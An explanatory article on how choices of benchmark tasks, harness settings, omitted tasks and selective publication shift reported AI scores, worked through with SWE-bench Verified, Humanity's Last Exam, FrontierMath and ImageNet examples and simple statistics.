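# How the choice of tasks and settings affects reported AI benchmark scores

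## What a benchmark score is and where selection enters

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do and to compare models. The public usually sees the score as a single percentage in a model announcement or a ranking. Companies choose models partly based on these scores, and researchers use them to judge how fast the field is progressing.

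A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on people's choices about which tasks belong in the benchmark, which of them to run, what prompt and software to give the model, and which results to print. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classified faces as male or female. It was right 90% of the time overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The same program would score higher on a test made up entirely of lighter-skinned faces.

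### From single attempts to one percentage

A task is one item of a benchmark and is scored separately. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 tasks. Each task gives the model the first lines of a short Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and automatic tests (7.7 per task on average) check whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened from a larger benchmark, is closer to a programmer's daily work. The model receives a real software project and a report of a problem in it, and must change the code so that the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed.

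A language model on its own only produces text. To repair a software project, it needs a harness, which is software that lets the model act on a task, for example by running commands, and passes the results back. Many papers call this a "scaffold". The configuration is everything about a run apart from the model and the tasks: the prompt, tools, harness, budget and number of attempts. A score therefore depends on the configuration as well as the model. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it, testers evaluate "the harness and the model working together".

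If a model tries all 500 tasks once, its score is the percentage it solves. A second run under the same configuration will give a slightly different score, because models pick their words partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. It tested six combinations of model and harness at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and repeated every run ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In one harness, Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of the tasks on average, 21.4% in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. Across all the configurations, the gap between worst and best run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not eliminate the gap, because the computers that serve the models also introduce small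 variations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one run as "one draw", and many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points, small enough that they could come from this variation.

The figure of 23.9% is a pass@1, which is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over attempts if there are several. It comes from 5,000 attempts, ten at each of 500 tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and it can be much higher. Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% for the coding model DeepSWE-preview, both from the same runs. On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each.

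Testers do not compute pass@5 by making exactly five attempts, which would give a noisy answer. They make a larger number m, count the c successes on each task, and work out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the m include at least one success:

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. They then average this over the tasks. If a model solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts, the task adds 0.3 to the pass@1 sum, while for pass@5 it adds 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

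Pass@1 and pass@k are not interchangeable. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per task the first model still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. Which measure matters depends on how the model will be used. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k answers, and most users have no such oracle.

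### Four points at which someone chooses

Selection first enters when a benchmark's builders write or collect candidate tasks and discard some, often for good reasons. Anthropic notes, for instance, that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the cause is usually a broken task rather than a weak model. Removing such a task is sensible, but it also raises every model's score. The full-benchmark score has every published task in its denominator, so the builders' choices determine what it means.

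Then a tester decides which tasks to run. Some tasks may cost too much, and others may fail to start on the tester's computers. The research group Epoch AI mentions that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. Such a run produces a score on a subset, meaning any part of a benchmark's tasks that someone scores or reports in place of the whole.

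The tester also has to set the configuration, which can change the score considerably. According to Epoch AI, a change of harness alone moves the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different allowances of computing resources after noticing that a strict memory limit can kill an attempt during a momentary spike in memory use, even if the attempt would otherwise have succeeded. Configuration becomes a source of bias when testers try many settings and keep whichever scores best on the same tasks they report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities, and advises evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and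 report on another.

Publication is the last point at which selection enters. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan observed that OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o reported scores on six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 a few months earlier. Even if all six scores are correct, readers may overrate the model if it did worse on the other four. Chan suspects this happened here but warns against assuming deceit, since even developers find it hard to know how well models perform.

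All four choices can produce a selection effect, which is a difference between the reported score and the score of interest, caused by how people chose tasks, settings or results. Contamination and grading errors also distort scores. Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers during training, and it can raise the score even when a tester runs and reports everything. A grading error is a wrong verdict on an attempt, as when Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a better solution for the customer than the grader allowed for.

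### What leaving tasks out does to a score

For omitted tasks the size of the selection effect follows from simple algebra. Suppose a tester includes a share f of a benchmark's tasks. Let I be the model's score on the included tasks, E the score it would have had on the excluded ones, and F the full-benchmark score. Since F is an average over all the tasks, it is a weighted average of the two parts:

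F = f × I + (1 − f) × E

Subtracting F from I gives

I − F = (1 − f) × (I − E)

The subset score exceeds the full score by the share of tasks excluded times the difference between the scores on included and excluded tasks. This holds for both pass@1 and pass@k because both are averages over tasks.

Survey researchers have long used the same identity for people who do not answer. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, apply it to a survey of clothing spending in which those who answer spend $201 on average. If 5% do not answer and would have reported $228, the survey's average is only $1.35 too low. If 40% do not answer and would have reported $501, it is $120 too low. The error is serious only when the missing share and the difference between those who answer and those who do not are both large.

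Suppose a tester leaves out 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, so the fraction left out, 1 − f, is 0.05. The model solves 285 of the remaining 475, and the tester reports 60%.

If the 25 omitted tasks are as hard for the model as the rest, it would have solved 15 of them. The full score would then be 300 out of 500, which matches the reported 60%. If the model would have failed all 25, the full score would be 285 out of 500, or 57%. The reported score would then be 3 points too high, which is 0.05 × (60 − 0).

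Omitting tasks can also make the reported score too low. If the model would have solved all the omitted tasks, the full score would be 310 out of 500, or 62%, which is 2 points higher than reported. Someone who knows nothing about the missing tasks can still say that the full score lies between 57% and 62%. The width of that range always equals the percentage of tasks left out, so it is 5 points here but would be 50 if the tester had run only half the benchmark.

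A three-point change in a score can reverse a ranking. If a second model solves 276 of the same 475 tasks, or 58.1%, and 14 of the omitted 25, it trails the first model by about 2 points on the subset. On the full benchmark, it solves 290 of 500 tasks, or 58%, and beats the first model, which scores 57% if it fails every omitted task. Comparing both models on the same subset is fair only to the extent that the omission raises both scores equally.

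### Why more attempts do not help

Scores carry random error as well, and its usual measure is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 60% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 55.7% to 64.3%. On a benchmark as small as HumanEval, the same score would have a standard error of 3.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score.

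This formula treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. Miller separates the resulting uncertainty into variation from which tasks were drawn and variation between the model's attempts at the same task. Repeated attempts reduce only the second kind. If difficulty is spread evenly, from tasks the model never solves to tasks it always solves, two attempts per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. For someone who cares only about the benchmark's own fixed tasks, the first kind doesn't apply, and enough attempts will make the random error as small as they like. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on the fixed tasks "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the larger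 pool "generalized accuracy", and recommends that evaluators state which they mean.

Under either reading, the selection effect, (1 − f) × (I − E), does not depend on the number of attempts. Further attempts at the included tasks make the estimate of I more precise but provide no information about E.

Suppose the 475 included tasks are spread evenly in difficulty, so that the model averages 50% on them, and it fails all 25 omitted tasks. The full score is then 47.5%, so the subset score is 2.5 points too high. With one attempt per task, the standard error from random variation between attempts is 1.9 points, and the confidence interval includes the full score. With ten attempts per task, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, and the interval, 48.8% to 51.2%, excludes the full score. With a hundred, the standard error is 0.2 points, but the subset score is still 2.5 points too high.

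Meng's *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* found the same thing on a much larger scale in polling for the 2016 US presidential election. Self-reported preferences from about 2.3 million voters estimated Donald Trump's vote share no more accurately than a true random sample of about 400 would have. Meng concludes that more data of this kind makes us more confident in wrong estimates.

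Repeating runs also doesn't remove the advantage of a favourable configuration, since a thousand attempts in a favourable harness measure very precisely how the model does in that harness. Repetition does reduce the gain from selecting among noisy results. A tester who ran Qwen3-32B ten times and reported only the best run would report 26.4%, when the average was 23.9%. That 2.5-point gain comes entirely from random error, and it would shrink if each of the ten results were an average over many attempts.

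## Tasks filtered when a benchmark is built or repaired

Builders discard candidate tasks before they publish a benchmark, and auditors later delete or correct tasks in the published set. In one case, discarding tasks doubled a model's score.

### How people cut SWE-bench to 500 tasks

SWE-bench, the larger benchmark behind SWE-bench Verified, draws its tasks from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. The tests in each task came with a programmer's original fix and check for that particular change, and some reject other correct fixes. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the problem report describes a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model must make the function issue a warning in the exact words the project's developers later agreed on, in a discussion the model never sees.

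OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company and the benchmark's creators tried to remove such tasks. They had 93 software developers examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the problem report was too vague and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 from any developer on either question was enough to remove the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including a few other faults, the process removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540.

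From these, OpenAI kept as many tasks as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest at random. The finished benchmark has 196 easy tasks (under 15 minutes), 259 medium ones (15 minutes to an hour) and 45 hard ones (over an hour).

The worst-rating rule removes more faulty tasks than a single rating would, but also more sound ones. If each developer independently spots a real fault 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound task 10% of the time, three developers will catch 97% of the faulty tasks but also discard 27% of the sound ones. OpenAI accepted the loss of sound tasks and described the filtering as probably overzealous.

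The filtering removed long tasks more often than short ones, so it could distort the score in a way that discarding sound tasks at random would not. About 22% of the 1,699 tasks (roughly 380) would have taken over an hour, and only 45 of those, or 12%, were kept, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. Long tasks may be faulty more often, or they may just give a reviewer more to object to. The ratings can't separate the two explanations, but either way the benchmark ended up with a smaller share of long tasks.

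With the best open-source harness of the time, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. If the reviewers kept 31.7% of the original tasks and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, the weighted-average formula from the previous section implies that it solved roughly 8% of the discarded tasks. The discarded tasks were therefore far harder to pass, though not all were impossible.

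OpenAI also checked whether the score rose only because the mix of tasks had become easier. If so, the score within each band of difficulty would have stayed the same, but scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold most of the tasks. This is good evidence that the reviewers removed many tasks that no solver could fairly pass. It is weaker evidence that they removed only such tasks, because the bands are wide and the reviewers may also have removed some of the harder tasks within each one. 33.2% is still a much better estimate than 16% of how often GPT-4o repairs a clearly described problem, though whether such problems resemble a programmer's real work is a separate question.

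### Keeping only the tasks that models fail

A benchmark stops distinguishing between leading models when they approach a perfect score. A common remedy is to build a new benchmark from questions that current models get wrong.

The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand experts in over a hundred subjects. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it contained no image. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Over 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human reviewers chose the final set from these.

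The models used for filtering still answered some of the remaining questions correctly when Phan and colleagues retested them. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The models' answers are partly random, so they had failed some questions by chance during filtering and could score higher on the retest without having improved. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

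In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidate tasks, a model solves 50 with probability 0.1 each and the other 50 with probability 0.5 each, so its expected score is 30%. The builders let it try every task once and keep only the tasks it fails, which leaves an average of 45 harder tasks and 25 easier ones. The model's score on these 70 tasks is zero by construction. On a second attempt, it can expect to solve 4.5 of the harder tasks and 12.5 of the easier ones, for a score of 17 out of 70, or about 24%.

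A second model might also average 30% on the candidate tasks, but with the tasks that are hard for it unrelated to those that are hard for the first model. For the second model, the filter acts like a random draw, so it still scores 30%. A ranking based on the filtered benchmark would put the second model 6 points ahead of the first, even though they are equally able.

A stricter filter widens the gap. If the builders keep only the tasks that the first model fails five times in a row, its later score falls to about 12%, while the second model stays at 30%. If the second model had the same strengths as the first, its score would also fall to about 12%. Filtering therefore also lowers the score of any model that resembles the one used as the filter, such as a later version from the same developer.

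*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this penalty on an earlier generation of language models by filtering four datasets with each of 18 models. The filtering algorithm trains many small classifiers on a filter model's internal representation of the text and removes the examples that the classifiers usually get right. Filtering made the datasets harder for nearly all the models. One dataset tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, and guessing would give a score of about 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on it before filtering, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model.

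When a tested model came from the same pretrained model as the filter used to build the dataset, it fell several places in the ranking of 18. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall and did not rise. The rest of the ranking also shifted with the choice of filter. Some of that shift is noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because a few lucky answers can change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. They found a similar pattern in a dataset of questions that people wrote to defeat a particular model. That model later scored markedly below chance, while most others scored about at chance.

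The models in these experiments were tiny by today's standards, but the worked example does not depend on model size. Humanity's Last Exam spreads the penalty over several filter models from three developers, which should be fairer than using a single filter. Its early results show no glaring unfairness. Grok 2, which was not used as a filter, scored 3.0%, in the same range as the filter models. But nobody knows what any of these models would have scored on the unfiltered submissions, so the penalty could still be there.

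### Wrong answers survive the filter

A model can also fail a question because the answer key is wrong. It will then fail every time, so a filter that keeps questions the model fails repeatedly will keep this one.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how many wrong labels pass a filter that keeps the images classifiers get wrong. It used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Human annotators have checked the labels of its 50,000 validation images twice since publication, so the wrong labels that pass the filter can be counted. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one common classifier gets wrong. All 66 of the classifiers that Guo used as a filter misclassify only 1,892 of the images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict have a wrong label.

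The arithmetic behind this is short. Let π be the share of wrong labels at the start, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the filter, and f the share of all images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

θ = π × c / f

In Guo's strictest filter, f is 3.8% and c works out at about 21%. Fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images passed, so a wrong label made an image about twelve times as likely to pass. Most of the correctly labelled images that passed had another problem, such as showing several objects. Only 11% of all the images that passed were what a benchmark builder wants, correctly labelled pictures of a single object that every classifier failed to recognise.

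The same formula suggests why Humanity's Last Exam was exposed to errors. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed the screening by models. Suppose that only 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and that no model matched a wrong key. Those 3% would have made up 16% of the questions that reached the human reviewers. The reviewers could catch some of them, but Phan and colleagues did not expect a reviewer to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

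Estimates of how many errors remain in Humanity's Last Exam differ widely. Phan and colleagues had experts check samples of the questions, removed or revised those that looked faulty, and reported a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, or about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published evidence directly contradicts 29% of the answers, and attributes this to the incentives used to build the benchmark. The estimates differ partly because they define errors differently. Phan and colleagues let the question's author reply and consulted several reviewers. When they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, their 18% rose to 25%.

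Human checking after filtering can keep label errors down. For ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier had misclassified, people picked out the clear pictures of a single object. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. It probably also helped that the classifier had only 200 classes to choose from instead of 1,000. Guo found that this lets through far fewer wrong labels than an equally strict filter with the full list.

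### Audits that start from failures

Once a benchmark is in use, auditors usually look for faults among the tasks that strong models fail. This is a sensible place to start, for the reason just given, but it means their figures describe an unusual group of tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of that benchmark. The company ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that the problem report did not include. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one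 task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% is the share of audited tasks that were flawed, which amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark could be higher than 16.4%, since the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Because o3 regularly passed those tasks, few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable solution. But they could easily have tests that accept bad solutions, and an audit of failures would never find those. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a project called *UTBoost*, which added new tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect repairs that the benchmark had accepted.

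Models sometimes solve flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the problem report does not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentions the later version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination. Suppose a model solves 400 of the full benchmark's 500 tasks, or 80%, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. Removing the flawed tasks would raise its score to 369 out of 418, or 88%. If none of its 400 successes were on flawed tasks, its score would rise to 96%.

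OpenAI responded by recommending a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts brought the number to 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

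The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, but they still leave out any faults that the automated filter missed. The audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the tasks, while the engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure, because a task with lax tests is broken but still solvable.

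The best model had meanwhile passed 587 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or 80.3%. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes may come from lax tests, others from contamination or a lucky guess at what a hidden test required. Nobody can therefore correct the score by assuming that the model failed every broken task.

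FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble, though at first it seemed sound. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be safe. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Because the 42% is a share of the whole benchmark, comparing it with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified does not show that SWE-bench Verified was in worse shape.

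### When only one kind of fault gets repaired

A scoring rule can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Auditors who check only the answers marked wrong find the first kind of error but miss the second, because the wrong answers that were accepted are marked correct.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 80 are sound, and a model solves 60 of those. The model also fails all ten tasks that reject right answers and passes all ten that accept wrong ones.

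| Tasks included | Number of tasks | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Without those that reject right answers | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Sound tasks only | 80 | 60 | 75% |

The original score is 5 points too low. Removing only the tasks that reject right answers makes it 3 points too high. Correcting the tasks instead of removing them gives almost the same result. If the model solves three quarters of the corrected tasks, as it does of the sound ones, its score rises to 77.5% after the first correction and falls to 75% after both.

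In this example, even the one-sided repair brings the score closer to the truth, but such a repair can also make a score less accurate. If five tasks rejected right answers and fifteen accepted wrong ones, the faults would happen to cancel out and the original score would be accurate at 75%. Removing only the five would raise it to 79%.

Guo measured the effect of corrected labels on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that a particular model had failed. About half of the images come from ImageNet and so have corrected labels. If the newly found labels are accepted in addition to the old ones, a model's score can't fall, and the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. The same model rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% under a stricter scoring, which accepts only what annotators found in the picture and so removes credit for matching a wrong label. (The starting figures differ because the stricter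 scoring leaves out images that contain no ImageNet object.) Under that scoring, 26% of the model's original errors became correct, but 13% of its original successes became errors.

How much the second fault matters depends on the kind of task. A hard mathematics problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so a model will seldom give the same wrong answer as a faulty key. Errors in FrontierMath should therefore have lowered scores much more than they raised them, and even a repair that checked passes and failures equally thoroughly would raise the scores. Classifiers choosing from a fixed list of labels match a wrong label in the key much more often. In programming, a thin set of tests may accept many bad solutions. Auditing only the failures is therefore more worrying for SWE-bench than for FrontierMath.

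### What repair is good for

Faulty benchmarks are still worth fixing. A task that rejects right answers lowers the highest score a model can reach, and as models improve, such tasks account for a larger share of their remaining failures. OpenAI began its February audit because the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

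*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough repair of Humanity's Last Exam, reviewed all 2,500 items. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores. On text-only items where the question or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. On the full text-only set, it rose from 33% to 43%. About a quarter of the text-only items must therefore have had a fault that affected scoring, because a 38-point rise on that share raises the overall score by about 10 points.

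Experts made the decisions in that review, but they had the results of eight attempts per question by several models, which drew their attention to questions where the models disagreed with the answer key. A wrong key that the models happened to match would have stood out less. Most of these questions ask for an exact answer, so any such errors left in the key probably did not inflate the new scores by much.

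Repairing a benchmark can change how models rank, though it often doesn't. The seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table rank in the same order before and after repair. The FrontierMath revision raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts as reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But Stanford's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* mentions a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place after a correction. The faults in such benchmarks can be trivial. When the expected answer was "$5", one grader marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong, which penalises a model for its formatting.

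The Stanford researchers Koyejo and Truong have a cheaper way to find faults. Their method looks for questions that unusually many models get wrong, has a language model comment on them, and passes them to human reviewers. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty. That figure is the method's precision and doesn't measure how many faults it missed. Because the search starts with questions that models get wrong, it is most likely to miss tests that are too lenient.

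The simplest protection against one-sided repair is to review some successes as well. OpenAI's engineers could, for example, have also reviewed 60 random tasks from the 362 that o3 solved consistently. If 6 of those had accepted wrong solutions, the estimate for all 362 would have been about 36 flawed tasks, nearly half the 82 they found by reviewing failures.

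## Tasks left out when a model is tested

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks gives a misleading score if the tester runs only some of the tasks and the rest are harder or easier. Readers who know how many tasks the tester ran can calculate the share omitted, but it is harder to know how the model would have done on those tasks. Often the only clue is why the tester left them out.

### Why tasks go missing

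Each task in SWE-bench Verified needs an old version of a Python project and the other software that version relied on, and some of these installations fail on some testers' computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions tests that need network access and project versions that clash with the software specified for them. A tester can find such tasks before testing any model by applying the original programmer's fix and running the tests. If they fail, a correct solution from a model would fail too. This check doesn't depend on any model's performance, and a broken installation has no obvious connection with a difficult bug, so the tasks left out should be roughly as hard as the rest. Similar problems have kept testers from running all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

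Tasks that are interrupted during the run are riskier to omit. Hard problems draw long answers, which are more likely to hit a time limit or lose their connection. A tester who dropped every interrupted attempt would therefore tend to drop hard tasks and raise the score. Epoch AI usually avoids this on FrontierMath by retrying and then marking whatever still fails as wrong, which can lower the score instead. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, 10 of 290 problems were marked wrong this way for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38%, lowering its score by at most 3.4 points.

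Network errors and timeouts affected Grok 4 on 8 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI was short of time and scored those attempts as they were, so they would generally count as wrong. The published score was 2%, or one problem. If Grok 4 had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely, because it solved hardly any of the others, but the published margin of error of 2 points doesn't account for the possibility.

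Cost is another reason to run fewer tasks. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-task version of the benchmark, one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $464. At the same price per task, the full 500 would cost over $4,600. Drawing tasks at random makes the score noisier but doesn't bias it. Epoch AI drew 100 FrontierMath problems at random to test DeepSeek-V3.2, not to save money but because the model's host returned many errors, and retried each problem until it finished. Skipping the most expensive tasks to save money is much worse than random sampling, because those tasks usually take a model longest and are probably harder than average.

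Some benchmarks have very incomplete results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* covers 82 entries, mostly combinations of a model and a harness, and 2,078 programming tasks in eight languages, but it has only 33% of the possible results. If an entry ran a third of the tasks, its full score could fall anywhere in a 67-point range, so two entries that ran different thirds can't be ranked by their raw scores.

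Testers may also lack permission to run the tasks. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so other developers can run only the few public problems. Private problems will be harder than public ones for a model that has seen the public ones in training, though there is no general reason for them to be harder. Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems even from OpenAI, so that it could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had.

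### SWE-bench Verified in four sizes

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) notes that the score leaves out 23 of the 500 tasks, which "could not run on our infrastructure", and names them. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) states that the company used the same 477 tasks for all its models.

Other testers left out different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500. Anthropic could run 489 when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It then fixed its installation problems, and *Introducing Claude 4* gives scores on all 500 for the new models.

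A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks amounts to 357.3 successes. (No whole number of successes out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, which suggests that OpenAI averaged several runs.) GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks would be 71.5% (357.3 successes) if it failed all 23 omitted tasks and 76.1% (380.3 successes) if it solved them all. The table gives the same calculation for other models. The GPT-5 Mini row comes from a public leaderboard, with Epoch AI's 16 omissions applied to it.

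| Model | Tasks counted | Score on those tasks | Lowest possible on 500 | Highest possible on 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| o3 | 477 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 500 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 63.7% | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini (leaderboard) | 484 | 59.8% | 57.9% | 61.1% |

Even if o3 had solved all 23 omitted tasks and GPT-5 had solved none, GPT-5 would still lead by about one point. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 scores higher under the company's own test conditions therefore doesn't depend on the omissions.

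The lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is less secure. GPT-5 would need to solve at least 7 of the 23 omitted tasks to beat 72.7% on the full benchmark. If these are as hard for it as the rest, it would solve about 17, so it probably keeps its lead. But the ranges alone don't prove this, and the two companies used different harnesses and prompts. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that told it to check its solutions thoroughly, and says the same prompt didn't help o3.

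Anthropic instead counted the 11 tasks it couldn't run as failures in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's main score, to match the official leaderboard. This cautious choice gives the model 62.3%, the bottom of its possible range. That score is almost certainly too low, since the model never got to attempt those tasks.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* also reports a score of 70.3% on only the 489 tasks, using a method that takes more computing power, in which the model makes several attempts and a scoring program picks one. The simpler method scores 63.7% on the same tasks, so the gain is 6.6 points. The difference from the main score of 62.3% is 8 points, but 1.4 of those points come from dividing by fewer tasks.

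### Whether the missing tasks are harder

OpenAI and Anthropic both published the names of the tasks they left out, and only four tasks are on both lists. Anthropic could run 19 of the 23 tasks that OpenAI couldn't, and OpenAI could run 7 of the 11 that Anthropic couldn't. Most of the failures therefore came from the testers' own computers, not from the tasks. Removing the 30 tasks that appear on either list leaves 470 that both companies could run, and each could have published a score on those without new testing.

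The omitted tasks come disproportionately from some projects, though. Of the 23 tasks OpenAI left out, seven come from the plotting library Matplotlib and only two from Django, a web framework that supplies nearly half the benchmark. This could affect scores if some projects are harder for models than others. Anthropic noted in an earlier post that its harness for Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't show the model image files, which made Matplotlib tasks especially difficult. Leaving out Matplotlib tasks would raise the score slightly in such a harness.

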